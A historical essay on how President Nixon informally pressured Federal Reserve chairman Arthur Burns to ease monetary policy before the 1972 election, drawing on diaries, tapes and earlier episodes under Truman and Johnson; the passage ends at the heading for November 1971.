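# Arthur Burns, Richard Nixon and informal pressure on an independent Federal Reserve

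## How the Federal Reserve was protected before 1970

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. In 1971 and 1972 President Richard Nixon pressed its chairman, the economist Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the presidential election of November 1972. Nixon had no lawful way to dismiss Burns over interest rates, so he relied on private conversations and their old friendship. The Fed held rates low before the vote, and Nixon won. Inflation then rose from below 4 percent in 1972 to over 12 percent in 1974, according to Nick Timiraos in Mint. Economists and historians still argue about how much of that inflation Nixon caused and whether Burns gave in to him or simply agreed with him. The episode has become the standard American example of informal pressure, which means trying to influence an official's decision without using any legal power over it.

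### What the Fed does and who decides

The Fed influences interest rates and the money supply. Its Board of Governors in Washington has seven members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Board oversees twelve regional Reserve Banks, each with its own president. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) makes the main decisions on monetary policy. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors and five of the Reserve Bank presidents, so the governors can carry any decision if they vote together.

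The federal funds rate is what banks charge each other for overnight loans. The FOMC moves it by buying and selling government bonds. When the Fed buys a bond, it pays with newly created money, so banks have more cash to lend and the rate falls. The purchase also adds to the money supply, which economists measure as M1 (cash and checking deposits) or M2 (M1 plus savings deposits and similar assets). The discount rate is what the Fed charges banks that borrow from it. In this period the Reserve Banks set it with the Board's approval. The funds rate is the Fed's main policy rate today, but in the 1960s the Fed preferred to work through the discount rate (Fessenden 2016, *1965*).

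Changes in either rate take time to affect the economy. Firms need time to respond to cheaper loans by building and hiring, and prices usually move later still. Economists call this delay the policy lag. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, finds that when presidential pressure leads to easing, prices rise gradually over several years.

### Why a president may want easy money

The lag gives a president facing an election a reason to want low rates at a particular time. Suppose lower interest rates take about a year to raise employment and about two years to raise prices. If the central bank cuts rates in the autumn before an election year, firms will be hiring when people vote, and inflation will rise after the inauguration. Economists call a boom before an election, followed by inflation after it, a political business cycle.

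William Nordhaus gave the idea its best-known formal treatment in 1975. In his model, voters judge a government by the recent state of the economy and forget the earlier years of its term. The government can lower unemployment for a while, but only with higher inflation. Its best strategy is therefore to accept unemployment early in the term and stimulate the economy as the election approaches. Over many elections, this produces more inflation than far-sighted voters would have chosen.

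The strategy can work only if workers and firms don't expect the inflation. If they do, they will raise wages and prices at once, and the extra jobs may never appear. The president must also be able to get the central bank to cooperate, which the Fed's legal protections were meant to make difficult.

### The protections in law

When Congress created the Fed in 1913, it gave two of the president's officials seats on the Board by virtue of their offices. They were the secretary of the Treasury and the comptroller of the currency, who supervises national banks, and they served with five appointed members who had ten-year terms. *Should the Composition of the Board of Governors be Changed?* (Hackley, 1970) traces how that arrangement ended. Senator Carter Glass, a founder of the Fed and former Treasury secretary, told the Senate in 1935 that he had attended one or two Board meetings at most but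 still "dominated the activities of the Board." The Banking Act of 1935 removed both officials from the Board from February 1936 and left seven governors with fourteen-year terms.

Hackley found no clear evidence in the record of the 1935 Act that the fourteen-year terms were meant to secure independence, although people often assume they were. The simpler explanation is that seven seats, with one term ending every two years, require fourteen-year terms. Independence was certainly a goal in 1913, when both wings of the Senate banking committee drafted their bills so that a new president could not appoint a majority of the Board in his first two years.

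Since 1935, Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act has allowed no more than one regular term on the Board to end in any two-year period. These terms end on 31 January of even-numbered years, according to the Federal Reserve's guide to Board membership. Nixon took office in January 1969, and the regular terms that ended in January 1970 and January 1972 gave him two of the seven seats to fill in his first term. If seats opened only when regular terms ended, a president would need until the start of his eighth year to appoint a majority of four.

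In practice, governors leave early. In 1952 the chairman correctly noted that no member had ever served a full fourteen-year term. If the average governor stays seven years, one seat opens every year, and a president fills four in a single term. A governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, but one finishing someone else's term can, which is a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. Governor Szymczak sat on the Board for 28 years, from 1933 to 1961, without ever serving a full term.

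Section 10 also lets the president remove a governor only "for cause". Under this for-cause protection, a president can remove a governor for misconduct but not for disagreeing about policy. Congress did not define the phrase, and its scope was still in dispute before the Supreme Court in 2026.

The president picks one governor to serve as chairman for four years, a shorter term that runs alongside his term as governor. Before 1970 the president could do so without a separate Senate vote, as the older wording in the notes to the US Code on GovInfo shows. Congress attached no for-cause clause to the chairmanship. It also did not fix a starting date, so the four years did not line up with the president's own term. Several chairmen, and President Kennedy in 1962, asked Congress to align the two so that a new president could soon choose his own chairman. Supporters argued that a chairman without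 the president's confidence would be of little use in economic planning. The few opponents feared that the chairman would look like a political appointee. Congress did not change this, so Nixon spent his first year in office with a chairman he had not chosen.

The Fed's last protection is that it funds itself, chiefly from interest on the bonds it holds, rather than through a yearly budget from Congress. The economist Wilcox (2026), in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have For Cause Protection*, counts this self-funding among the traditional pillars of Fed independence, along with the long overlapping terms and the for-cause rule.

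| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen-year terms, one ending every second year | Replacing most of the Board soon after an election | The choice of new members, including for seats that fall vacant early |
| Removal of governors only for cause | Dismissal over interest rates | Asking for a resignation, attacks in the press |
| Four-year designation of the chairman, out of step with elections | Installing a new chairman on taking office | Refusing a second designation, or letting the chairman hope for one |
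| The Fed's own income | Using the budget as a threat | Threatening new legislation |
| No Treasury seat on the Board since 1936 | A cabinet member's vote in Board decisions | Conversation, praise, and private calls to the chairman |
| Twelve votes on the FOMC | Setting policy through one obedient official | Persuading the chairman to bring the others along |

Reserve Bank presidents also have weaker protection than governors. Wilcox points to Section 11(f) of the Act, which lets the governors dismiss the presidents. A White House that had won over a majority of the Board might therefore influence their five votes on the FOMC.

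### The Accord of 1951

All of these rules were in force by 1936, yet from 1942 to 1951 the Fed let the Treasury decide what interest rates should be. This period is the clearest reason to distinguish legal independence, the freedom from political control that statutes give an institution, from actual independence, the freedom it exercises in practice. In 1950 the Fed had the same legal independence as it would have in 1955, but almost no actual independence.

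The arrangement began as war finance in April 1942, when the Fed, at the Treasury's request, promised to hold the rate on short-term Treasury bills at 3/8 percent. It also informally capped the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5 percent. As Romero explains in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*, the Fed had to keep rates down by buying whatever bonds investors wished to sell at the corresponding prices, and every purchase added to the money supply, whether or not the FOMC wanted more money. After the war, consumer prices rose 17.6 percent from June 1946 to June 1947.

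President Harry Truman wanted to keep the cap anyway. He felt a moral duty to the citizens who had bought war bonds, and he remembered that his own bonds from the First World War had lost value. In 1948 he declined to reappoint Marriner Eccles as chairman and never told him why. Eccles stayed on as a governor, with a term that ran to 1958.

Prices rose sharply again during the Korean War, and on 31 January 1951 Truman summoned the whole FOMC to the White House, which no president had done before. According to Hetzel and Leach (2001), in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, the committee's own memorandum of the meeting recorded no commitment to Truman, but the next morning his press secretary announced that the Board had pledged to keep government securities stable for as long as the emergency lasted. Eccles, acting alone, gave the memorandum to the newspapers. He was still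 on the Board because the law had allowed Truman to take away only his chairmanship.

The committee's members were divided. One governor, James Vardaman, believed that in such an emergency he should do what the president asked as commander-in-chief. Senators urged the new chairman, Thomas McCabe, to wait. The committee instead told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing situation in the bond market. The Treasury had debt to refinance and needed to settle the dispute, and on 4 March the two sides announced the agreement now known as the Accord. The Fed would support the price of certain notes for a short time, after which the market would set bond prices.

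The statute alone did not protect the Fed, and a more popular president than Truman might have won the dispute. Hetzel and Leach argue that Truman let the matter go because he would have needed Congress to overrule the Fed, at a time when a lending scandal had already damaged him and his quarrel with General Douglas MacArthur was about to make things much worse.

Truman also showed that the for-cause rule gave little protection to a chairman he wanted gone. Right after the Accord he asked McCabe to resign, and McCabe did, on the condition that his successor be acceptable to the Fed. Truman chose William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated the Accord for the Treasury. Many at the Fed and on Wall Street concluded that the appointment had put the Treasury back in control.

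They had misjudged Martin. Before appointing him, Truman had asked Martin to commit to stable rates. Martin refused and, according to Mint, which cites Robert Bremner's biography, told him that "markets will not wait on kings". Once in office, Martin let rates rise when he thought inflation called for it. Accounts differ on when the two men met by chance on a New York street, but they agree that Truman answered Martin's greeting with one word, "traitor".

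### Johnson and Martin

Martin stayed for nineteen years, and the pressure came back in nearly every administration. A lecture by Bremner, which the Richmond Fed published alongside Wood's *William McChesney Martin, Jr*, describes a case that fits the political business cycle. During the 1956 election campaign, Treasury Secretary George Humphrey told Martin that the administration wanted lower rates and that he should resign if he meant to go on opposing the president. Martin replied that he would resign if the administration was "violently opposed" to him. President Eisenhower backed Martin, and Humphrey dropped the matter. Martin had spent four years building his relationship with Eisenhower, which the Federal Reserve Act did not guarantee.

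Lyndon Johnson was harder to handle. He was paying for a growing war in Vietnam and large domestic programmes, and low interest rates held down the cost of government borrowing, as Marketplace's *A president and his Fed chair clash. Sound familiar?* (2020) points out. Johnson urged the Fed to wait for the January 1966 budget before tightening, while hiding the true cost of the war from the Fed and most of Congress. Martin learned from Senator Richard Russell that war spending was running about 25 percent above the official numbers.

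On 3 December 1965 the Board voted 4–3 to raise the discount rate from 4 to 4.5 percent, with Martin in the majority. He had warned his colleagues beforehand that the question was whether the Fed was to be "run by the administration in office". Two days later Johnson called him to his ranch in Texas and told him his action was "despicable". According to Fessenden, Martin answered that the Federal Reserve Act gave the Board responsibility for interest rates and that on this occasion its decision had to be final. Johnson wanted to fire him, Marketplace reports, but Martin kept his job and the increase stood.

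This was a victory for independence at the time, as historians usually describe it, but it did not last. Inflation averaged 1.5 percent a year from 1952 to 1965 and 4.5 percent from 1966 on. In spring 1967 the Fed cut the discount rate back to 4 percent on the understanding that Johnson would finally push for a tax increase. Johnson held off until 1968, and by then prices were rising faster. Martin later told Congress that the Fed had been "unwilling to take any real risks".

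It is difficult to say how much of this was pressure. Drechsel treats Johnson's dealings with the Fed as political pressure and uses them as a second test case alongside Nixon's. Fessenden gives more weight to a divided FOMC, misleading indicators, and Martin's belief that monetary policy had to adapt to the budget Congress passed. Martin and his colleagues spoke of independence "within the government", and a chairman who thinks that way will seek a bargain with the president before a fight. The 1967 rate cut could have come from such a bargain without any threat from Johnson.

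Martin did not claim success. At his White House farewell party, just before Burns took over, he told the guests that the country was in "the wildest inflation since the Civil War."

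## 1960 to September 1971: the appointment of Burns and the first pressure

Arthur Burns, Martin's successor, was an old friend of the president. He had moved to the United States from Austria when he was ten, and became a professor of economics at Columbia University and president of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute that studies recessions. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, which keeps his papers, he also chaired President Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers from 1953 to 1956. Nixon was vice president at the time, and the two men kept in touch.

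### The warning of March 1960

In March 1960, as Nixon prepared to run for president, Burns told him that the economy would probably dip before the November election. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams 2006) quotes Nixon's account from his 1962 book, *Six Crises*. Burns wanted the government to loosen credit at once and, where it could justify the expense, to spend more on defence. Nixon took the advice to Eisenhower's cabinet, where he met strong opposition to acting unless a major recession was clearly on the way. Nixon wrote that Burns "turned out to be a good prophet." Unemployment rose before the vote, and Nixon lost to John F. Kennedy by a very small margin.

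The economist Herbert Stein, who later advised Nixon, confirmed that Nixon believed the rise in unemployment had contributed to his defeat. The election was so close that almost anything could have made the difference, and a losing candidate has good reason to blame the economy rather than his own campaign. On 19 March 1971, Nixon reminded Burns of the warning while they discussed how early to stimulate the economy for the next election. The transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971* shows that they remembered it differently. Nixon thought Burns and the labor secretary had come to his office in the Capitol, while Burns recalled making a telephone call in late February.

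The 1960 episode also helps explain Burns. He recommended easier credit because he expected a downturn, and the same step would have helped his friend Nixon win. Eleven years later he told Nixon that doing right by the economy had never conflicted with serving Nixon's political interests, which was true of 1960.

### Counselor, then chairman

Burns advised Nixon again in the 1968 campaign. After winning, Nixon created the title Counselor to the President for him and gave him cabinet rank. American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The President's Men*, a television series about the new administration, attributed this to their long association. Burns had not wanted a White House job. He writes in *Transcript of Arthur F. Burns' Handwritten Journals* that he gasped when Nixon told him of the appointment on 21 January 1969, and that Nixon smiled and started to leave before he could object. Burns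 caught him at the door and asked about a different post, wanting to know whether Nixon had heard that Martin was reluctant to leave the Fed around 1 July. Nixon replied that Martin would go, as the two of them had arranged.

Martin stayed until his term ended in January 1970, and he kept money tight in the meantime. In an interview kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1996), Stein recalled that "the whole Nixon team" had wanted looser money in 1969 and that Martin's reluctance annoyed them. According to *In the Beginning*, a study of the Fed from 1970 to 1975, many people in Washington saw Burns's White House post as a place to keep him until the Fed chairmanship opened up.

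Burns's year in the White House also showed how he and Nixon handled a disagreement. In the summer of 1969 Nixon decided to support a guaranteed minimum income for poor families, which Burns had spent months opposing. Rather than tell him in person, Nixon sent John Ehrlichman, then a White House lawyer and soon his chief domestic adviser, to say that Burns should not worry, because Nixon did not expect the plan to get anywhere. Burns was appalled, and wondered whether Nixon lacked the courage to face him. He considered resigning but decided against it, partly because he did not want to damage an old friend. Instead he went on television and praised the parts of the plan he could honestly support. Nixon telephoned him twice that evening to say how much his loyalty meant.

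### The talk of October 1969 and the swearing-in

Nixon announced Burns's nomination in October 1969. On 23 October, he explained to Burns how they would work together, according to a passage in Ehrlichman's memoir *Witness to Power* (1982) that Abrams reprints. Nixon complained that Martin had always been six months too late and said he was counting on Burns to keep the country out of a recession. Burns answered that he did not like to be late. Nixon told him to come and see him privately at any time. "I know there's the myth of the autonomous Fed," Nixon said, and he warned that a senator might ask about their friendship when the Senate considered confirming Burns as a governor. He said appearances would be important and set up a back channel in which Burns would pass messages through Ehrlichman, and Ehrlichman would call Burns.

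Ehrlichman published this dialogue in 1982, thirteen years after the event. There is no recording to check it against, since Nixon did not install his taping system until early 1971, and Burns wrote nothing in his diary between 21 August 1969 and 7 November 1970. Ehrlichman had also served a prison sentence over Watergate by then and had little reason to protect Nixon. The exact words are best read as a reconstruction.

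The substance of Ehrlichman's account is easier to believe, and only the remark about a "myth" depends entirely on his word. Two months before the talk, Burns had written about Ehrlichman acting as Nixon's messenger. A tape log at the Miller Center shows Ehrlichman meeting Burns in the Oval Office on 14 April 1971 before Nixon came in. On the tape of 19 March 1971, Nixon drew the same contrast with Martin and showed the same worry about appearances. Ehrlichman was also not trying to make Burns look like a puppet, since the same memoir, as *In the Beginning* quotes it, calls Burns "one of Nixon's political fathers" and says he was never in real danger of being dominated.

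In public Nixon described a more proper arrangement. On 30 January 1970, Time magazine reported, he called the Fed independent and Burns "one of the most independent men I know." At the swearing-in the next day, according to the remarks printed in Financial History (2019), he said that he respected the Fed's independence but had strong views and would convey them. He named the official channel, which was his meetings with the chairman, the Treasury secretary and the head of the Council of Economic Advisers, and did not mention Ehrlichman. With the budget director, the group was known as the Quadriad. He then joked that he hoped Burns would "independently" conclude that the president's views were the ones to follow, a remark that people later remembered.

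Burns soon began reporting to Nixon in private. On 9 March 1970, five weeks into the job, he sent Nixon a confidential note showing how the money supply had grown since he took over, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nixon's Influence on Fed Revealed*, which covered the later release of White House papers. He pointed out that the Fed had started to ease on 10 February, at the first FOMC meeting he chaired. The recession that began in December 1969 is enough to explain the easing without a political motive. Over the next year, unemployment rose from 3.9 to 5.9 percent and the federal funds rate fell from 8.71 to 4.82 percent. The note is more revealing because no law required the chairman to give the president a private account of his results.

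### The diary as evidence

For the next year and a half, the best evidence of what Burns saw and felt is his diary, which he kept in two spiral notebooks between January 1969 and July 1974. He gave the Ford Library a photocopy, which the library kept closed after opening most of his other papers. His widow, Helen, later gave the library the originals. His handwriting is so hard to read that the library's staff needed his former secretary to correct their transcript, and some words remain doubtful. The historian Robert Ferrell edited the diary for publication as *Inside the Nixon Administration* (2010).

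Burns kept his diary irregularly, sometimes writing weeks after the events. A long gap from August 1969 covers his nomination, his swearing-in and his first nine months at the Fed. He was also writing about himself, though his account of one important meeting can be checked against a tape.

On 19 March 1971 Burns went to see Nixon to complain about hostile stories that the White House staff was giving to the press. Two days later he wrote down what he had said, in seven numbered points. He told Nixon that their friendship was one of the three that had counted most in his life. He said that the good of the economy and Nixon's political interests had never conflicted, and that if they ever did he would tell Nixon at once so that they could look for a solution together. He also said that the press attacks had no influence on Fed policy. Burns wrote that Nixon seemed pleased and preferred a slow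 recovery that would gather momentum in 1972.

The tape confirms the warmth and the slow recovery, but it also contains promises that Burns left out. Nixon reminded him that he had set a goal of five percent growth in the money supply, and Burns replied that he had already got it up to six. Nixon then said they should think about "goosing" the economy in late summer and autumn to affect the following year, because there was "a hell of a lag," and Burns twice answered "Exactly."

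The surviving part of the recording has gaps, and Burns's agreement with Nixon in the president's office does not show how he would vote at the FOMC. He may have been humouring Nixon. Even so, the diary is a more reliable record of Burns's feelings than of his commitments, and his accounts of standing firm need support from other sources.

### Burns's campaign over wages and prices

The open quarrel between Burns and the White House was about wages and prices. From May 1970 Burns called for an incomes policy, meaning direct government action to hold down pay and prices, by persuasion or by law. Nixon's economists and his budget director, George Shultz, opposed the idea, and so did Nixon at first.

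On 20 November 1970, Burns argued to Nixon at length that the country had a new problem, sizeable inflation in the middle of a recession. A recession normally slows price rises, because firms short of customers can't charge more and workers short of jobs can't demand higher wages. This time unemployment had risen by two percentage points within a year, yet inflation had fallen only from 6.2 to 5.3 percent. Burns believed that costs, above all wages, were now pushing prices up regardless of demand. He did not think faster money growth would end the recession, because people were hesitating to spend the money they already had. He wanted tax changes to restore confidence, and he gave Nixon ten proposals for bringing down wages and prices directly.

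Abrams describes this as a campaign for wage and price controls (legal limits on pay and prices) and treats it as evidence that Burns kept considerable political independence. That seems right, although Burns wanted a review board to examine large increases, which was milder than what Nixon eventually did. When Nixon asked him in June 1971 whether he favoured a freeze, Burns answered "Not now," and said milder measures should come first.

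For more than a year, in speeches and testimony to Congress, Burns kept recommending a wage and price policy that the president's advisers disliked, and he lost a good deal of Nixon's goodwill as a result. His resistance was limited, though, because the Fed had no power over wages and prices. His argument also gave him less reason to fight inflation with the powers he did have, because if high interest rates could no longer slow prices, they would only put people out of work. He told Congress in the summer of 1971 that "the rules of economics" were not working as they used to.

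Burns also sometimes resisted pressure on interest rates. By his own account, he told Nixon at the end of April 1971 that short-term rates needed a prompt increase, for domestic and international reasons. The federal funds rate was 5.07 percent that July, slightly higher than the 4.82 percent in January.

### Summonses, letters and messengers

Nixon's simplest way to press Burns was to speak to him directly. Economists have since counted such contacts to measure political pressure on the Fed, but the counts don't capture how much the conversations differed.

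On Saturday 5 December 1970, Nixon telephoned while Burns was packing for California, where he was to speak about incomes policy at Pepperdine College. Burns wrote in his diary that his heart sank because he knew at once what the call was about. Nixon said he was sure Burns would not want to air their differences in public, and that he himself would move towards an incomes policy in time. Burns offered to read out the relevant pages, did so quickly and nervously, and won Nixon's approval. He insisted in the diary that he had already written the speech with great restraint to avoid talk of a confrontation, which, if true, means the pressure had affected the speech before Nixon called.

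By the spring of 1971 unemployment had been near 6 percent since the autumn, Nixon's approval rating had fallen from 56 to 49 percent between New Year and April, and he had dropped behind his likely opponent in the polls, according to Econlib's *Nixonflation*. At a Quadriad meeting on 5 March he lost his temper because Burns had told Congress that the economy lacked confidence, not money, and he demanded that his officials make economic news sound cheerful. Burns thought that Nixon "looked wild" and at moments seemed to be going mad. He replied that the head of the Council of Economic Advisers, Paul McCracken, could not get away with distorting the facts, and Nixon turned on him for wanting to make a name for himself. Afterwards Burns decided that Nixon would do anything to win re-election, but that he was still Nixon's best friend and would serve him best by standing firm.

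The harshest meeting took place on Monday 28 June. Burns had asked for a private talk, but he arrived to find John Connally, the new Treasury secretary, waiting to join them. Nixon told Burns that he had rejected the review board and that everyone in the economic field must now speak with one voice, Connally's. He conceded that Burns had a special status but said that he too should conform to announced policy, because the public knew they were friends and took Burns's opinions for the administration's. Visibly uncomfortable, Nixon also admitted that his announcements lost their drama when officials had already recommended the measures.

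Burns wrote ten days later that he had seen "uncontrolled cruelty" in Nixon's face. He had told Nixon he was due to testify to Congress that Wednesday and would repeat his views, because he could not honestly pretend to have none. When Nixon warned that people in Washington would see a breach between them, Burns replied that he had always been Nixon's true friend and expected to remain so.

Nixon's economists put their pressure on the Fed in writing. In August 1970 McCracken sent Nixon a memo in which he praised Burns's leadership, proposed still faster money growth, and denied any wish to take over monetary policy. He also made the political argument that the president would be held accountable for the results of the Fed's actions. By early November 1971 Burns had received a stern letter from Nixon himself, telling him to expand the money supply.

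Nixon also sent messages through other people. The speechwriter William Safire called Burns the day before the Pepperdine speech to offer help with the text and mention the president's concern. Shultz brought messages about seats on the Board and, in August 1971, about the coming economic package. Connally warned Burns in March 1971 that White House staff members were out to get him and advised him to see Nixon. Using go-betweens let Nixon deny requests later and avoid arguing with a man who knew far more economics than he did. Burns could never be quite sure whether a message came from the president or only from the staff, and he usually gave Nixon the benefit of the doubt.

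### The press campaign of July 1971

Unfriendly stories about the Fed had been appearing since 1970. In November of that year Burns told Shultz that the "White House children" should stop feeding gossip to the press, and Shultz agreed with him. Later that day a *Newsweek* reporter told Burns that Shultz was the main source. Burns complained to Nixon in March 1971. Nixon promised to stop the stories, and by 12 April they had ended.

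In late July, a month after Burns had refused to keep quiet, several newspapers reported that the White House was thinking of curbing the Fed, either by doubling the Board from seven governors to fourteen or by bringing the Fed into the executive branch. Nixon had appointed only one governor so far, Burns himself, so seven new ones would have given him eight of the fourteen seats. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported a smaller version, with five extra governors. Herbert Klein, the White House director of communications, confirmed that there had been general discussions about whether the Fed had too much power, while an unnamed senior official called the proposals "bananas." *In the Beginning* traces these reports through the *Congressional Record* and finds that most commentators thought Nixon was sending Burns a message. Congress, which the Democrats controlled, would have had to pass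 a law to enlarge the Board.

The other story, which someone gave to reporters, was that Burns was asking for a large increase in his own salary. It was false, but it made him look like a hypocrite because he had spent a year urging workers to accept smaller raises. Safire recounts the campaign in his 1975 memoir and, according to Abrams's summary, Burns had actually suggested a pay cut. In Burns's slightly different version, he refused an increase and insisted that any raise should go only to his successor.

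In his entry of 12 August, Burns wrote that a Mr Shumway, who worked in Klein's office, had planted it on behalf of Charles Colson, a presidential aide. He wondered whose tool Colson was, and listed Ehrlichman, the chief of staff H. R. Haldeman and possibly Nixon. He did not say how he had learned any of this, so the link from Shumway to Colson is an informed participant's belief, and the link from Colson to Nixon is a guess.

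The guess that Nixon ordered the pay story is plausible. He had shown in the spring that he could stop such stories within weeks, and he had just failed to silence Burns face to face. On 24 July, in a taped remark that History News Network quotes, he told Haldeman that a "Jewish cabal" in the government was working with people like Burns, who was Jewish. None of this proves that he ordered the story, but he let it stand for about a week before denying it.

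Nixon denied the story at a press conference on 4 August, saying that Burns had turned down a raise. Burns rang that day to thank him. Nixon called back on the 5th and said, unprompted, that he did not have the slightest intention of changing the structure of the Fed. Burns noticed that Nixon never mentioned where the story had come from, but he described the public denial as generous. He believed that the campaign had backfired. He wrote that the public had condemned the leak, and that the spectacle had alarmed financial opinion abroad and brought a dollar crisis closer.

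### Overruled and flattered at Camp David

The crisis came within days. Since the Second World War the United States had let foreign governments exchange their dollars for gold at a fixed price, and by 1971 they held far more dollars than it could redeem. From 13 to 15 August, Nixon met his economic advisers in secret at Camp David, the presidential retreat, to settle a package of measures. Burns had already tried to save the gold link through Connally, Shultz and the Treasury's Paul Volcker, and thought he had failed.

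Burns described the weekend in his second notebook. He argued that a tough wage and price policy and a tax on imports would get other countries to adjust their exchange rates without the United States breaking its promise on gold. He feared trade and currency wars like those of the 1930s. Nobody else took his side. Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold and froze wages and prices for ninety days.

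Burns had asked for a move toward controls, but Nixon had his own reasons for imposing them. UDaily's *Nixon tapes research unearths surprises* reports that in February 1971 Nixon said on tape that peacetime controls "will not work" and discussed them as a cosmetic measure that it was still too early to use. The article describes research by Abrams and his colleague James Butkiewicz, who conclude that Nixon wanted controls to hide inflation until after the election. Burns, who observed Nixon firsthand, similarly wrote that the 1972 campaign governed Nixon's choices mainly, if not entirely.

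Burns nevertheless promised his support. He agreed with most of the package, was not certain that he was right about gold, and thought a Fed chairman could not responsibly attack the decision in public. Shultz and Safire both told Burns that Nixon had been anxious about such an attack, and Nixon worked hard to prevent one. He deferred to Burns in the discussions, kept recalling their old friendship, and pointed out that Burns was sitting in the chair Khrushchev had used during his talks with Eisenhower. Safire reported that Nixon had called Burns a rare jewel. Everyone received a Camp David jacket, and Burns was also to get a set of glasses. Burns left believing he now had a free hand in choosing the next member of the Board, but he and Nixon disagreed about it before the end of the year.

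Burns kept receiving invitations through September, to a concert at the Kennedy Center, church services, a meeting with union leaders and a cabinet meeting with wives. Nixon also asked him, through Safire, to go on television in support of a tax bill. On 10 September Nixon spoke to Burns and Connally as "friends" and "politicians" and told them he meant to put off a settlement with other countries on trade and currencies until after the election, because toughness towards foreigners was popular. He asked them not to repeat any of this to their staffs, so Burns was expected to keep the president's electoral timetable from his own staff, although the matter directly affected the Fed. Burns warned Nixon that the delay could set off trade wars, but thought he had changed nothing.

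### Why Nixon needed no legal power

None of these methods required the power to dismiss Burns. A summons worked because he chose to come. Newspaper reports of the plan to enlarge the Board could put pressure on him even if the plan never reached Congress, and the pay story needed only a reporter willing to print it.

In the autumn of 1970 Nixon offered Burns the post of Treasury secretary. He may simply have wanted a better secretary than the one he had, but the move would also have vacated the Fed chairmanship and taken Burns from a job Nixon could not remove him from to one he could. Burns was tempted, but refused partly because, he wrote, "I like my independence."

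The law affected how Burns behaved. By his own account, he answered back at the meeting of 5 March 1971, while McCracken, who served at the president's pleasure, was too frightened to speak. The account fits the two men's positions. McCracken was out of office by the end of the year, and Burns stayed until 1978.

Nixon's hold over Burns came from their friendship, which Burns valued more than most things a president could legally take away. After the June meeting, Burns wrote that his position was a special case under the Constitution and that giving in would be legally and morally wrong. He also wrote that Nixon would accept him in future "only if I suppressed my will."

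## October 1971 to November 1972: the taped conversations and the Fed's decisions

In the summer of 1971 the Fed was still willing to tighten. On 15 July the Board approved a higher discount rate for four of the Reserve Banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Board approves increase of discount rate at the Reserve Banks* (1971). By February 1972 the Fed had cut that rate twice, and the federal funds rate had fallen from 5.32 to 3.43 percent. Over the same months Nixon's taping system recorded Burns telling the president about the cuts, and Nixon asking George Shultz how much further they could push Burns.

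Most of the published dialogue comes from Abrams, who transcribed the tapes himself because no official transcripts existed. In *What happened when Richard Nixon wanted more control over interest rates*, a radio report by Malone and Childs, he recalls putting on earphones at the National Archives and trying to make out garbled conversations on reels. The telephone calls are clear, but background noise and people talking at once cover many of the words in the Oval Office recordings. Archivists have written a subject log for each tape, listing the time, the people present and the topics, but no dialogue. The logs are a useful check on Abrams and conflict with his account on two points.

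Abrams also compiled the percentages in the table below, except the discount rate for October 1971, which is calculated from the quarter-point cut of 10 November.

| Date | Discount rate | Federal funds rate | M1 growth, annual rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | 6.0 | 8.71 | 4.5 (all of 1970) | 3.9 |
| 1 January 1971 | 5.5 | 4.82 | 6.8 (all of 1971) | 5.9 |
| 1 July 1971 | 4.75 | 5.07 | 4.6 (July to December) | 6.0 |
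| About 10 October 1971 | 5.0 | 5.32 | 4.25 (August and September) | – |
| 10 November 1971 | 4.75 | 4.93 | – | 5.8 (October) |
| 10 December 1971 | 4.5 | 4.59 | – | 6.0 (November) |
| 14 February 1972 | 4.5 | 3.43 | 10.0 (previous two months) | 5.7 |
| 1 July 1972 | 4.5 | 4.49 | 7.6 (January to June) | 5.6 |
| 1 November 1972 | 4.5 | 5.06 | – | 5.3 |

The Fed eased most steeply between the autumn of 1971 and February 1972, when the funds rate reached its lowest point. The rate rose during the rest of the election year, and by 1 November it was almost exactly where it had been in July 1971. The discount rate stayed at 4.5 percent until after the election.

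M1 growth slowed in the second half of 1971, but M2 grew 13.4 percent over the year as a whole, compared with 7.4 percent in 1970. Abrams thinks Nixon and Shultz probably watched M1, as most economists then did. By that measure, the Fed had slowed money growth as the election approached, and much of the pressure on Burns that winter was about M1.

### October: Burns still resists

On the morning of 7 October 1971 Nixon and Burns spoke briefly by telephone about the second phase of wage and price controls, which was to follow the ninety-day freeze. The topics in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 10-121* include a speech draft, interest rates, stand-by controls and unemployment. In a television address that evening Nixon announced a Committee on Interest and Dividends, headed by Burns, to persuade banks and companies to hold down interest rates and dividends voluntarily.

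As chairman of the Fed, Burns might have to raise interest rates while he was asking banks to keep them down as chairman of Nixon's committee. The committee role also gave him a part in running the president's economic programme, which the 1935 Act had tried to keep separate from the Fed by taking the Treasury secretary off the Board.

The first conversation that Abrams transcribes took place in the Oval Office later that month. He dates it 10 October, a Sunday, but the Nixon Library's *Conversation 607-011* gives 29 October, from 11:01 to 11:30 a.m., and the archivists' log, in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 607-11*, has the same date. The conversation, in which Burns resisted, was therefore only twelve days before the first rate cut.

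Nixon told Burns that he did not want to "go out of town fast," which probably meant losing the election, and that his would be "the last Conservative administration in Washington." Some people were saying that the banks had too much money to lend, and Nixon called this liquidity problem "just bullshit." Burns answered that monetary policy had already produced "lots of liquidity" and that his critics disagreed about whether money was too tight or had "gone wild." He did not want to see interest rates "exploding." Abrams takes this to mean that easier money could lead lenders to expect inflation and demand higher rates. Nixon asked whether they were stuck with a recession in 1972, and Burns said no and predicted a recovery.

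Burns also said that he could "lose control of my Board," and he had some reason to worry. The Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Discussion* (1971) lists eleven voting members at the FOMC meeting of 19 October, and Burns was the only one Nixon had appointed. The others had no friendship with the president to protect, and they could outvote Burns if he moved too far ahead of them.

On 29 October Burns promised Nixon a recovery but did not promise a change in policy. Abrams told Malone and Childs that Burns was "still holding out" then, and the transcript supports Abrams's account.

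### November: the first cut

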